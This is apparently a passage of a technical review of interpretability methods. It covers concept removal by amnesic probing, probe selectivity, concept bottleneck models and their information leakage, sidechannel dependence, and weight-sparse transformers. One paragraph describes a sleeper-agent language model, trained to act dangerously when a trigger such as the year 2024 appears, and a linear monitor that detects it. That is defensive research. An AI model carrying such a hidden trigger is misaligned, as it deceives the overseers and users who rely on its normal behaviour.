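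Modern language models learn from such varied text that almost any linguistic property could help with some prediction, so researchers can rarely say in advance which concepts are useless. To find out, they have to remove a concept and measure how performance changes.

### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into a tool for removal. To stop a linear probe with weights w from working, they subtract the part of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction:

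h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The probe's output is now zero for every input. Removing one direction is rarely enough, however. Suppose one unit's activation is fur plus noise and another's is the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1). If the noise is 1 and fur is 4, the activations are (5, 1), and removal turns them into (3, 3). Without fur they are (1, 1), and removal leaves them unchanged. The original probe can no longer detect fur, but a new one could still use the difference between 3 and 1. Elazar and colleagues therefore train another probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

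They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In this test the word was visible in the input, so the unmodified model was right 94% of the time. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions from the 768 available.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
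|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries are easy for a probe to read, but removing them at this point in the model does not affect accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowers accuracy by about 28 points more than removing random directions does. In a version of the test that hid the word, accuracy fell by 74 points for conjunctions but only 9 for nouns. After the removal, BERT would replace function words with unsuitable content words, such as "rotate" for "and".

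Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the comparison with random directions gives little support for this. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost no information, and only about 5 points of the 87-point drop in accuracy are specific to grammatical relations. When the word was hidden, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by the researchers' own rule is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

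Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in performance (rank correlation 0.09), though six are too few to rule out a relation. The raw accuracies are also hard to compare, because always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities but only 32% for the 12 parts of speech.

The layer where a probe reads a concept most accurately is not necessarily the layer where the network depends on it most. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information hurt performance most around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would therefore have missed layer 3.

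Li and colleagues tried a coarser removal on GPT-2. For each of five linguistic tasks, they removed the 96 of its 144 attention heads (parts that pass information between words) that mattered most. Language-modelling loss rose from 3.42 to between 7.04 and 7.64. Removing 96 random heads raised it to 6.94, so most of the damage was not specific to any property. The tasks' rankings by probe accuracy and by importance are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Parts of speech ranked first for accuracy and third for importance, named entities and coreference (which words refer to the same thing) each ranked one place higher for importance, and the last two tasks kept their places. Li and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not reflect importance, but this experiment doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

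If performance stays the same after a concept is removed, the network may still use it. Barez and colleagues note that the network may hold another copy of the concept or have another way to compute the answer. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word left unmasked. Probes on later layers could still read the part of speech, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild the concept from what remains. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the removed directions may carry other concepts.

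### How much should removal cost?

Nikoulina and colleagues tried to prove that removing linguistic information must harm a language model. Let H be entropy, the average amount of information in something, measured in bits. Let W be a sentence and T its labels, such as a part of speech for each word. The labels follow from the sentence, so their share of its information is

ρ = H(T) / H(W)

Let x be the model's activations for one word, and x̃ a version with all information about T removed. Both T and x̃ come from the sentence, and they have no information in common, so together they cannot hold more than the sentence does:

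H(T) + H(x̃) ≤ H(W)

This leaves at most (1 − ρ) · H(W) for x̃. If x originally held σ · H(W) bits about the word the model has to predict, removing T must destroy at least

(ρ + σ − 1) · H(W)

bits of it, and the loss should rise by about the same amount. With a 100-bit sentence, 40 bits of labels and 70 bits about the word, x̃ can hold at most 60 bits, so at least 10 are lost.

The example also shows why the proof is of little use for real sentences. The example depends on a single word accounting for 70% of the information in the sentence. A more realistic 20-word sentence might contain 120 bits, with one word accounting for at most 10 of them. Then σ is at most about 0.08, and the formula guarantees a loss only if ρ exceeds about 0.92. Nikoulina and colleagues' estimates of ρ range from 0.17 to 0.43. With these values the formula gives a negative number, so there may be no loss.

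The idea that concepts with a larger ρ matter more did hold up in their experiments. They removed several kinds of labels from BERT's last layer with the same method as Elazar and colleagues, retrained the output layer, and measured the rise in loss:

| Labels removed | ρ | Rise in BERT's loss |
|---|---|---|
| named entities | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| parts of speech, 50 tags | 0.36 | 0.70 |
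| parts of speech, 48 tags, other texts | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Researchers can estimate ρ from labelled text without a language model, so it could be an easy way to guess which concepts a model needs. But the number of directions removed may explain some of the pattern. Nikoulina and colleagues also made artificial labels with gradually decreasing ρ by merging the rarest tags. The loss rose more steeply once ρ passed about 0.4, and they attribute this to the method having to remove many more directions. They did not compare their results with the effect of removing random directions, which did a lot of damage in Elazar and colleagues' experiment.

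### Autoencoder features or raw activations?

For some purposes, a concept only needs to be present in the network. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers had trained to behave dangerously only when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. A simple linear detector recognised the triggered behaviour almost perfectly, without being trained on examples of the trigger or the behaviour. Such a monitor has to be accurate, but the direction it reads need not cause the behaviour.

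The features of a sparse autoencoder cannot contain more information about a concept than the raw activations, because the autoencoder computes them from those activations. They could still improve such detectors when labelled examples are few or unreliable. If one feature already represents fur, training the probe only requires picking out that feature, whereas a probe on raw activations needs a weight for every unit.

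*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the two kinds of probe in four difficult situations: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Autoencoder features also helped find misleading patterns and poor labels in datasets, but simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results. The features may be easier for people to inspect, but they gave no reliable advantage in detecting concepts.

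### Control probes and interventions together

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) combined a probe, control tasks and an intervention. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks, telling them once to reason step by step and once to answer immediately. They then copied the activations of single tokens from the reasoning into the immediate-answer run and recorded whether the model answered correctly. They used a linear probe to predict, from the activations alone, which copies would lead to a correct answer.

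Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a working copy above a failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. It averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Copies from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position. To test for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position a random label and trained control probes on those labels. For Llama, the original probe scored 0.836 and the control 0.615, a difference (called selectivity) of 0.221. Another control kept each position's success rate but shuffled which copies had worked, which gave a selectivity of 0.284. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

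The probe's score was not significantly related to the model's accuracy on a task. Llama solved only 0.4% of multistep arithmetic problems when it had to answer immediately, yet the probe scored 0.88 on them. The reasoning contained activations that could produce the right answer, and a probe could recognise them.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested whether the difference between working and failing activations affects the answer. For each question, they averaged each group of activations, subtracted half of the failing average from the working average, and turned the model's last activation before the answer toward the resulting direction. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached by reasoning step by step. Finding the working activations requires the correct answers, so this is not a practical way to improve a model. A single direction for a whole task, averaged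 over its questions, brought no improvement.

They built these directions from averages because a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the concept it detects. In the toy example, the probe for fur had weights (1, −1), but adding fur changes only the first unit, so fur's direction is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.71. In the real models, the similarity between a probe's weights and the direction it detects was typically 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. An experiment that removes or strengthens a concept along the probe's weights may therefore miss much of the concept, even if the probe is accurate.

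## How much accuracy is lost when a model must predict through named concepts?

On photographs, the measured accuracy loss ranges from zero to almost 14 percentage points. It is smallest when the named concepts almost determine the answer. When they don't, a model can still match an ordinary network's accuracy, but usually because its final step receives information that the concept names don't cover.

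### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into a first part that estimates the named concepts and a second part that predicts from those estimates alone. Most networks can be converted by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match the labels for its concept. The model needs these labels only during training.

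Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. An independent bottleneck trains the two parts separately, so the second part learns from the true concept labels. A sequential bottleneck trains the first part, then trains the second on the first part's estimates, mistakes included. In the toy classifier, if the first part often misses the wheels of flying aeroplanes, the second can learn that sky without wheels still means "aeroplane". A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once to minimise

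loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts

With a small λ, training can distort the concept estimates to improve the final prediction. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network whose units need not match any concept.

### Bird species and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the three versions on two tasks. The first was identifying a bird's species out of 200, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The X-ray errors below are root mean squared errors. Ordinary networks do not estimate concepts, so their concept errors come from linear probes.

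| Model | X-rays: error in grade | X-rays: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the birds, the joint bottleneck lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the other two bottlenecks lost more than six. Koh and colleagues conclude that there is no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, although they acknowledge some on the birds.

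One of their control models learned to predict the concepts as a side task but could use all its activations to name the bird species, and it was wrong only 16.2% of the time. Learning the concepts therefore helped a little, and the loss in accuracy came from forcing the model to name the species from the concepts alone.

Both tasks are well suited to a bottleneck. Radiologists use the same ten concepts when they grade a knee. For the birds, the researchers replaced the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". All birds of a species therefore share the same 112 labels, which work almost like a code for that species.

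A calculation by Koh and colleagues suggests why a bottleneck can even improve accuracy. They assume that the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input and that the answer is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With very large training sets, the error that an independent bottleneck makes from having limited data, divided by the same error for an ordinary model, is at most

( (k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² )

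Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1. In this case of the constraint argument, the concepts exclude nothing useful and leave the model less to learn. The X-ray results fit this case, since a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it.

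The bottleneck also helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network was wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models were wrong 48% to 50% of the time. Each species appeared on only one type of background in training, but a concept such as "black wings" appeared on many because many species share it.

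### Correcting the concepts by hand

A person can overrule a bottleneck model's concept estimates and see how the answer changes. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that concept to "absent", and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing estimates with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

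The models that were most accurate without corrections did not gain the most from them. Once all ten concepts had been corrected, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate of the three, because its second part was trained on true concept labels. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint X-ray model trained with a low λ of 0.01, because its second part had learned to use information other than the concepts.

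### The limit set by an incomplete list

Suppose that 100 photographs all show wheels but no fur and no sky. Sixty are cars and forty are aeroplanes in hangars. If the second part of the model receives the same three values for all of them, it has to treat them all alike. Answering "car" is right 60% of the time. Answering "car" at random in a share q of cases is right with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is never more than 0.6. No bottleneck can therefore exceed 60% on these photographs, however good its two parts are. Over a whole dataset, the limit is

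highest accuracy = Σ p(c) · max p(y | c)

where the sum covers every combination of concepts c, and the maximum is over the possible answers y. If 20% of all photographs fall into the ambiguous group and the concepts settle the rest, the limit is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. A fourth concept, "wings", could raise it to 100%.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez name an insufficient set of concepts as one of two causes of the problems they study in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They measure it with a completeness score, which is the information the concepts give about the answer divided by the information the concepts and input give together. Suppose there are two equally common answers, and the concepts settle half the cases but leave both answers equally likely in the rest. The answer holds one bit of information, and the concepts supply half a bit on average. If the input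 settles every case, completeness is 0.5, and a model that predicts from the concepts alone can be at most 75% accurate.

The limit applies only when the second part receives identical values for two photographs. In most bottleneck models it receives graded scores, which are rarely exactly the same even when the photographs show the same concepts.

### How a concept score can reveal the answer

Suppose the first part gives each of the 60 cars a wheel score of 0.91 and each of the 40 aeroplanes a wheel score of 0.93. Both scores correctly mean "has wheels", so concept accuracy is 100%. The second part can compute

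aeroplane score = 1,000 × (wheel score − 0.92)

which is −10 for every car and +10 for every aeroplane. Accuracy on these photographs is also 100%, well above the limit of 60%. The explanation would read "aeroplane, because it has wheels". The aeroplane does have wheels, but so do all the cars, so the wheels cannot be the reason for the answer.

This is leakage, and neither accuracy nor concept accuracy can detect it. Correcting the concept reveals it. If a person confirms the wheels by setting the score to 1, the aeroplane score becomes 80 for every photograph, and the model classifies all the cars as aeroplanes. Rounding the scores before passing them to the second part also reveals the leakage, because accuracy then drops to 60% or less.

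*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as the information that the graded scores add about the answer once the rounded concepts are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c is the set of rounded concepts, and ĉ is the set of graded scores. The 60–40 split in the example leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and the graded scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.97 bits.

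Joint training rewards a model for encoding the class in small differences between concept scores. Lowering the wheel score for cars from 0.93 to 0.91 raises the usual concept loss by only about 0.02, but using that difference to tell cars from aeroplanes can lower the average loss on the answer by up to 0.67.

### Leakage in experiments

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential bottleneck to tell odd from even handwritten digits through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false. The true concept labels could therefore support at most 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

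The first part was not trained on the odd-or-even task, so it could not have learned a code for it. But its score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture is from looking like a 4, so the score carries some information about what the picture does show. The scores for the two concepts were correlated with the main direction of variation among the pictures (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone separates odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Even concepts defined by random cuts through the data leaked information, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

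In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. These two concepts determine the answer unless they disagree, in which case it depends on the third quantity. This experiment is the case with a completeness of 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a "yes" case above a "no" case, counting ties as half. With the true concept labels, a tie occurs only when the two labels disagree in both cases. This happens a quarter of the time, so the best possible score is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. A network trained on the true labels reached that score. The joint bottleneck scored 0.999, so it must have learned the missing quantity and encoded it in the two concept scores.

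Mahinpei and colleagues also added a third unit, with no label, to represent the missing concept. The new unit did not reliably learn it, and the labelled units still leaked information. Concept whitening did not prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other, and each axis summarises a map of activations that can hold further information.

Leakage can account for all of a model's apparent success. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used two collections of artificial pictures, MPI3D and Shapes3D, in which the task was to name an object's shape and the concepts described other properties that say little about shape. They also used three collections of photographs and deliberately kept only some of the available concepts. These are the accuracies:

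| Dataset | Ordinary network | Joint bottleneck | Autoregressive bottleneck, yes-or-no concepts | Minimal bottleneck, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| birds | 77.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| animals | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

The joint bottleneck recognised shapes almost perfectly, even though its concepts hardly describe shape. On the photographs, blocking leakage with yes-or-no concepts lowered accuracy by 4.9, 2.1 and 1.2 points compared with the joint bottleneck. These drops are better estimates of the accuracy lost to an incomplete concept list than the gap between the joint bottleneck and the ordinary network, which is almost zero. Concept accuracy was nearly the same for all the models, at about 84% to 85% on CIFAR-10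 and 96% on the birds, so it could not be used to detect leakage.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it is passed to the second part, so 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1. An early recommendation was to combine rounding with training the two parts independently. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that this lowers performance because the two parts cannot adapt to each other during training.

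Rounding doesn't fully prevent leakage either, since yes-or-no concepts can still leak information when there are many of them. Ten irrelevant concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and if the first part's mistakes on them follow a pattern, the combination can reveal the class. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes the same point about irrelevant concepts.

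Havasi and colleagues keep the yes-or-no concepts and try to recover the lost accuracy in two ways. To make up for missing concepts, they add a sidechannel of yes-or-no values with no assigned meaning. They also trace some of the loss to predicting each concept separately in the model's first part. If a blurred photograph could show either a dog or a car, separate predictions may produce an object with both fur and wheels. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, each with the earlier ones as input, so once it has predicted fur, it assigns wheels a low probability. Predicting concepts in sequence is slow, and after a person corrects one concept, the model must sample repeatedly to update the others.

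Almudévar and colleagues keep the scores graded but penalise any variation that the concept doesn't explain. Their minimal bottleneck pulls a unit's raw score towards 3 when its concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the raw scale, the wheel scores of 0.91 and 0.93 are 2.31 and 2.59. The pull brings them closer together, and the noise hides most of the remaining gap.

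To check the result, they trained classifiers to predict properties outside the concept list from the scores, and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the concepts explain. On MPI3D, this reduction fell from 28.1% for the joint bottleneck to zero at the strongest setting. On CIFAR-10, it fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, so leakage may still contribute to the minimal bottleneck's 70.5% accuracy there.

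This check can also miss leakage of the answer itself. At the weakest setting on Shapes3D, the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the properties tested, the colours of the floor and walls. But the scores still contained information about the shape, which the model named correctly every time, compared with about 30% of the time at the strongest setting.

A more direct test is to train a model on shuffled concept labels, which no longer match the pictures. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this was true of bottlenecks with yes-or-no concepts and of the paper's own model, which learns how concepts depend on one another. But a "label-free" bottleneck, whose concepts come from a language model instead of human labels, was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with true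 ones. Replacing its concept estimates with the correct values sharply lowered its accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues still see a use for graded concept scores. If a model predicts the answer better from graded scores than from rounded ones, the concept list is probably irrelevant or incomplete, and experts can look for what is missing.

### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, chose to widen the bottleneck. For each concept, their model computes two lists of numbers from the input: v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

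v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

Suppose that for a dog the fur concept has v⁺ = (2, 5), v⁻ = (−2, 0) and p = 0.9. The mixture is (1.6, 4.5). For a cat, v⁺ might be (2, −5), which gives (1.6, −4.5) with the same v⁻ and p. The first number indicates fur in both cases, while the second distinguishes dogs from cats. A person who corrects the concept sets p to 1 or 0, which selects v⁺ or v⁻. Training applies such corrections at random a quarter of the time, so the model learns to respond to them.

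The extra capacity matters most when concepts are missing. On a task using celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, the model had six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six such concepts allow only 64 combinations, so a bottleneck that rounds each concept to yes or no can predict at most 64 of the classes. The embedding model was about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, it was up to 45 points better than bottlenecks with one number per concept.

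Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that the model avoids a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their interpretability score groups inputs whose lists for a concept are similar, then checks whether the inputs in each group have the same label for that concept. The score measures only whether the list contains the concept, so in the example, a group of dogs and a group of cats would both score perfectly for fur even though the lists also reveal the species.

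Their own results suggest that each list holds much more than its named concept. Within the lists for "has white wings", birds of the same species formed clusters. The model also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks did, which they attribute to task information remaining in the "wrong" list. Almudévar and colleagues tested embedding models and found that the lists held more information from outside the concept set than an ordinary network's activations did on MPI3D (43.2% compared with 35.0%) and CIFAR-10 (27.2% compared with 19.8%), but not on Shapes3D.

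### Measuring dependence on a sidechannel

A sidechannel lets unnamed information openly bypass the concepts instead of being hidden in their scores. Koh and colleagues suggested adding one when the concept list is incomplete, but warned that a person could then no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because the sidechannel might carry that concept too. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats concept embedding models as sidechannel models too, with the lists of numbers as the sidechannel.

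They measure how much a model depends on its sidechannel by switching it off. The model makes one prediction normally and another with the sidechannel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Then

Sidechannel Independence Score = share of inputs for which both predictions are the same

A model that never needs its sidechannel scores 100%. Scores can also be high when the classes are imbalanced. If 90% of the inputs belong to one class, both predictions will usually be that class, whatever the sidechannel contributes. The score also leaves out the sidechannel's effect on the model's confidence, because it counts only changes of answer.

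The paper's example of a confidence interval is too narrow. Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. Narrowing it to two points either way would require about 4,600 inputs.

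A model may use its sidechannel even when the concepts contain everything it needs. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present (the XOR function), and the second part is linear, which makes it easy to read. It adds w₁ if the first concept is present, w₂ if the second is, and a constant b, then answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The four cases require

w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

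The first two inequalities add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while the last two add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy them all. The sidechannel can solve the problem by carrying two new values, "first but not second" and "second but not first", which the linear part then adds. The completeness score is perfect because the concepts determine the answer, but the prediction comes entirely from unnamed values.

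Debot and Marra tested this on MNIST-Addition, where the input is two handwritten digits, the concepts say which digits they are, and the answer is their sum. At first, even models with a flexible second part used the sidechannel heavily, although they didn't need it. Debot and Marra then penalised differences between the predictions with and without the sidechannel. With this penalty, flexible models reached high accuracy with almost no dependence on the sidechannel. Linear models were either accurate and fully dependent on it, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

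Part of that trade-off arises because the linear models make a separate yes-or-no decision for each possible sum. For the sum 7, the pairs 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count while 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 don't, which is the XOR problem again. A linear model that instead chose the sum with the highest score could add perfectly. It would give each sum s the score s · (a + b) − s²/2, where a and b are the two digits, and this is always highest at s = a + b.

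A model that learns logical rules also failed at first, although rules can express addition. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it was nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence. The apparent trade-off had come from a poor method of learning rules.

CelebA showed a more genuine trade-off. Debot and Marra predicted whether a face was labelled "male", "young" or "attractive" from the remaining attributes, which don't fully determine the answers. Models trained only for accuracy depended substantially on their sidechannels, and stronger penalties generally reduced both this dependence and accuracy. However, the first reductions in dependence lowered accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear model lost 0.19 points with the penalty, falling from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalty also moved most of the total weight for "young" to the concepts. Many of the largest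 weights had belonged to unnamed sidechannel values, but with the penalty they belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

The model may still rely on its sidechannel despite the smaller weights, because doubling a sidechannel value and halving its weight makes the sidechannel look half as important without changing any prediction. The independence score is better evidence because such rescaling doesn't affect it. The comparison also uses the most accurate model trained with a penalty, so 0.19 points is the accuracy lost when the model depends less on the sidechannel, not when it stops using it entirely.

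### Accuracy gaps in 2026

Most recent image bottlenecks need no human concept labels. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a vision-language model scores how well each picture matches each phrase. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that a common version of this design does not depend on its concepts at all. It multiplies a picture's activations h by one matrix to get concept scores and by a second to get the answer:

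answer = W₂ (W₁ h) = (W₂ W₁) h

The two steps amount to a single linear classifier on the original activations. If there are enough concepts, W₂ can undo whatever W₁ did, just as AlexNet's next layer can undo a rotation. Such a model was still more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, when its concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs". Terms from Roman law worked as well.

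Tapli and colleagues therefore made the first step non-linear. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts then fell by about 25 points on ImageNet100. They say that this change forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but considerable leakage is still possible. Their model was 85% accurate with relevant concepts, so it must still be about 60% accurate with irrelevant ones, compared with 1% for guessing.

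Distillation reduced the loss of accuracy. In distillation, the bottleneck is trained both to predict the correct label and to match the output of a more accurate teacher, here a linear classifier on the same activations. The teacher scores every class, so its output also indicates which wrong answers are nearly right.

| Dataset | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation | Teacher | Remaining gap |
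|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 5.8 points |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 11.9 points |

Distillation closed about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. It adds no concepts to the bottleneck, so it cannot raise the accuracy limit set by an incomplete concept list, and it may lead the second part of the model to rely on leakage. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models still need to be tested for this.

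The gap depends heavily on the networks used. With the same image network on ImageNet100, changing the vision-language model that supplies the concept scores reduced the gap from 5.7 points to 1.2. With the strongest image network, the best combination reached 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for the teacher. The gap may be this small because better models supply better concept scores, or because their scores leak more information.

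Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, come closer still to the teacher by letting the task choose the concepts. Their candidates are the features of a sparse autoencoder. In each round, the method finds pictures on which the bottleneck disagrees most with an opaque teacher, looks at the regions that the teacher uses and the bottleneck ignores, and adds the feature that best explains the difference. The table gives the number of concepts selected and the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, for graded scores and for yes-or-no concepts:

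| Dataset | Graded: concepts | Graded: gap | Yes-or-no: concepts | Yes-or-no: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten easy classes | 34 | +0.3 | 90 | +0.1 |
| ten dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 89 | +0.3 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 141 | −0.9 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 79 | −1.2 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 335 | +0.7 |
| seven skin conditions | 447 | −2.2 | 465 | −4.6 |

The average gap is −0.4 points with graded scores and −0.9 with yes-or-no concepts. The small difference suggests that most of the method's accuracy does not depend on fine gradations in the scores. With about 100 concepts, the gap to a trained teacher was at most 0.2 points on two text tasks, sorting news stories by topic and sorting sentences from medical abstracts by their role.

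These gaps are not directly comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, whose model had to use concepts people had chosen in advance. *AnyBottle* selects features that reproduce the teacher's answers and names them afterwards. It usually also adapts the autoencoder to the teacher first, which reduced the gap on skin conditions from 12.4 points to 2.2. For tasks with many classes, it can start with one class-specific feature per class, but saying that something is a rose because the rose feature is active explains little.

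The names can also be wrong. The automatic system named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several pictures that activate it seem to show a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for the thousands in a full autoencoder dictionary.

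## How much capability does a language model lose when it is trained to have readable circuits?

A language model trained to have small, readable circuits can predict text as well as an ordinary model, but it currently needs about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Adding a layer of named concepts at the end of a model requires far less extra compute, mainly because it leaves the rest of the model as opaque as before.

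### Training with nearly all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code and kept nearly all the weights at zero during training. Pruning a finished network, by contrast, removes connections that the network has already learned to use. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. Each token has a list of numbers, called residual channels, that every layer reads from and adds to.

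After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the number of nonzero weights falls to its target about halfway through. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

An ordinary unit can write a little to every channel, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of channels. A unit with only a few connections can't do this, so concepts tend to end up in a few places. Limiting activations alone still allows concepts to be mixed. Barez and colleagues describe an activation function called SoLU, which makes units compete so that a few become strongly active for recognisable concepts. The other units keep small activations that mix many concepts, and a later rescaling step can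 amplify these activations again.

### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they divide the model into nodes, each of which is one MLP unit, one attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. They give each node an on–off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input.

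The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

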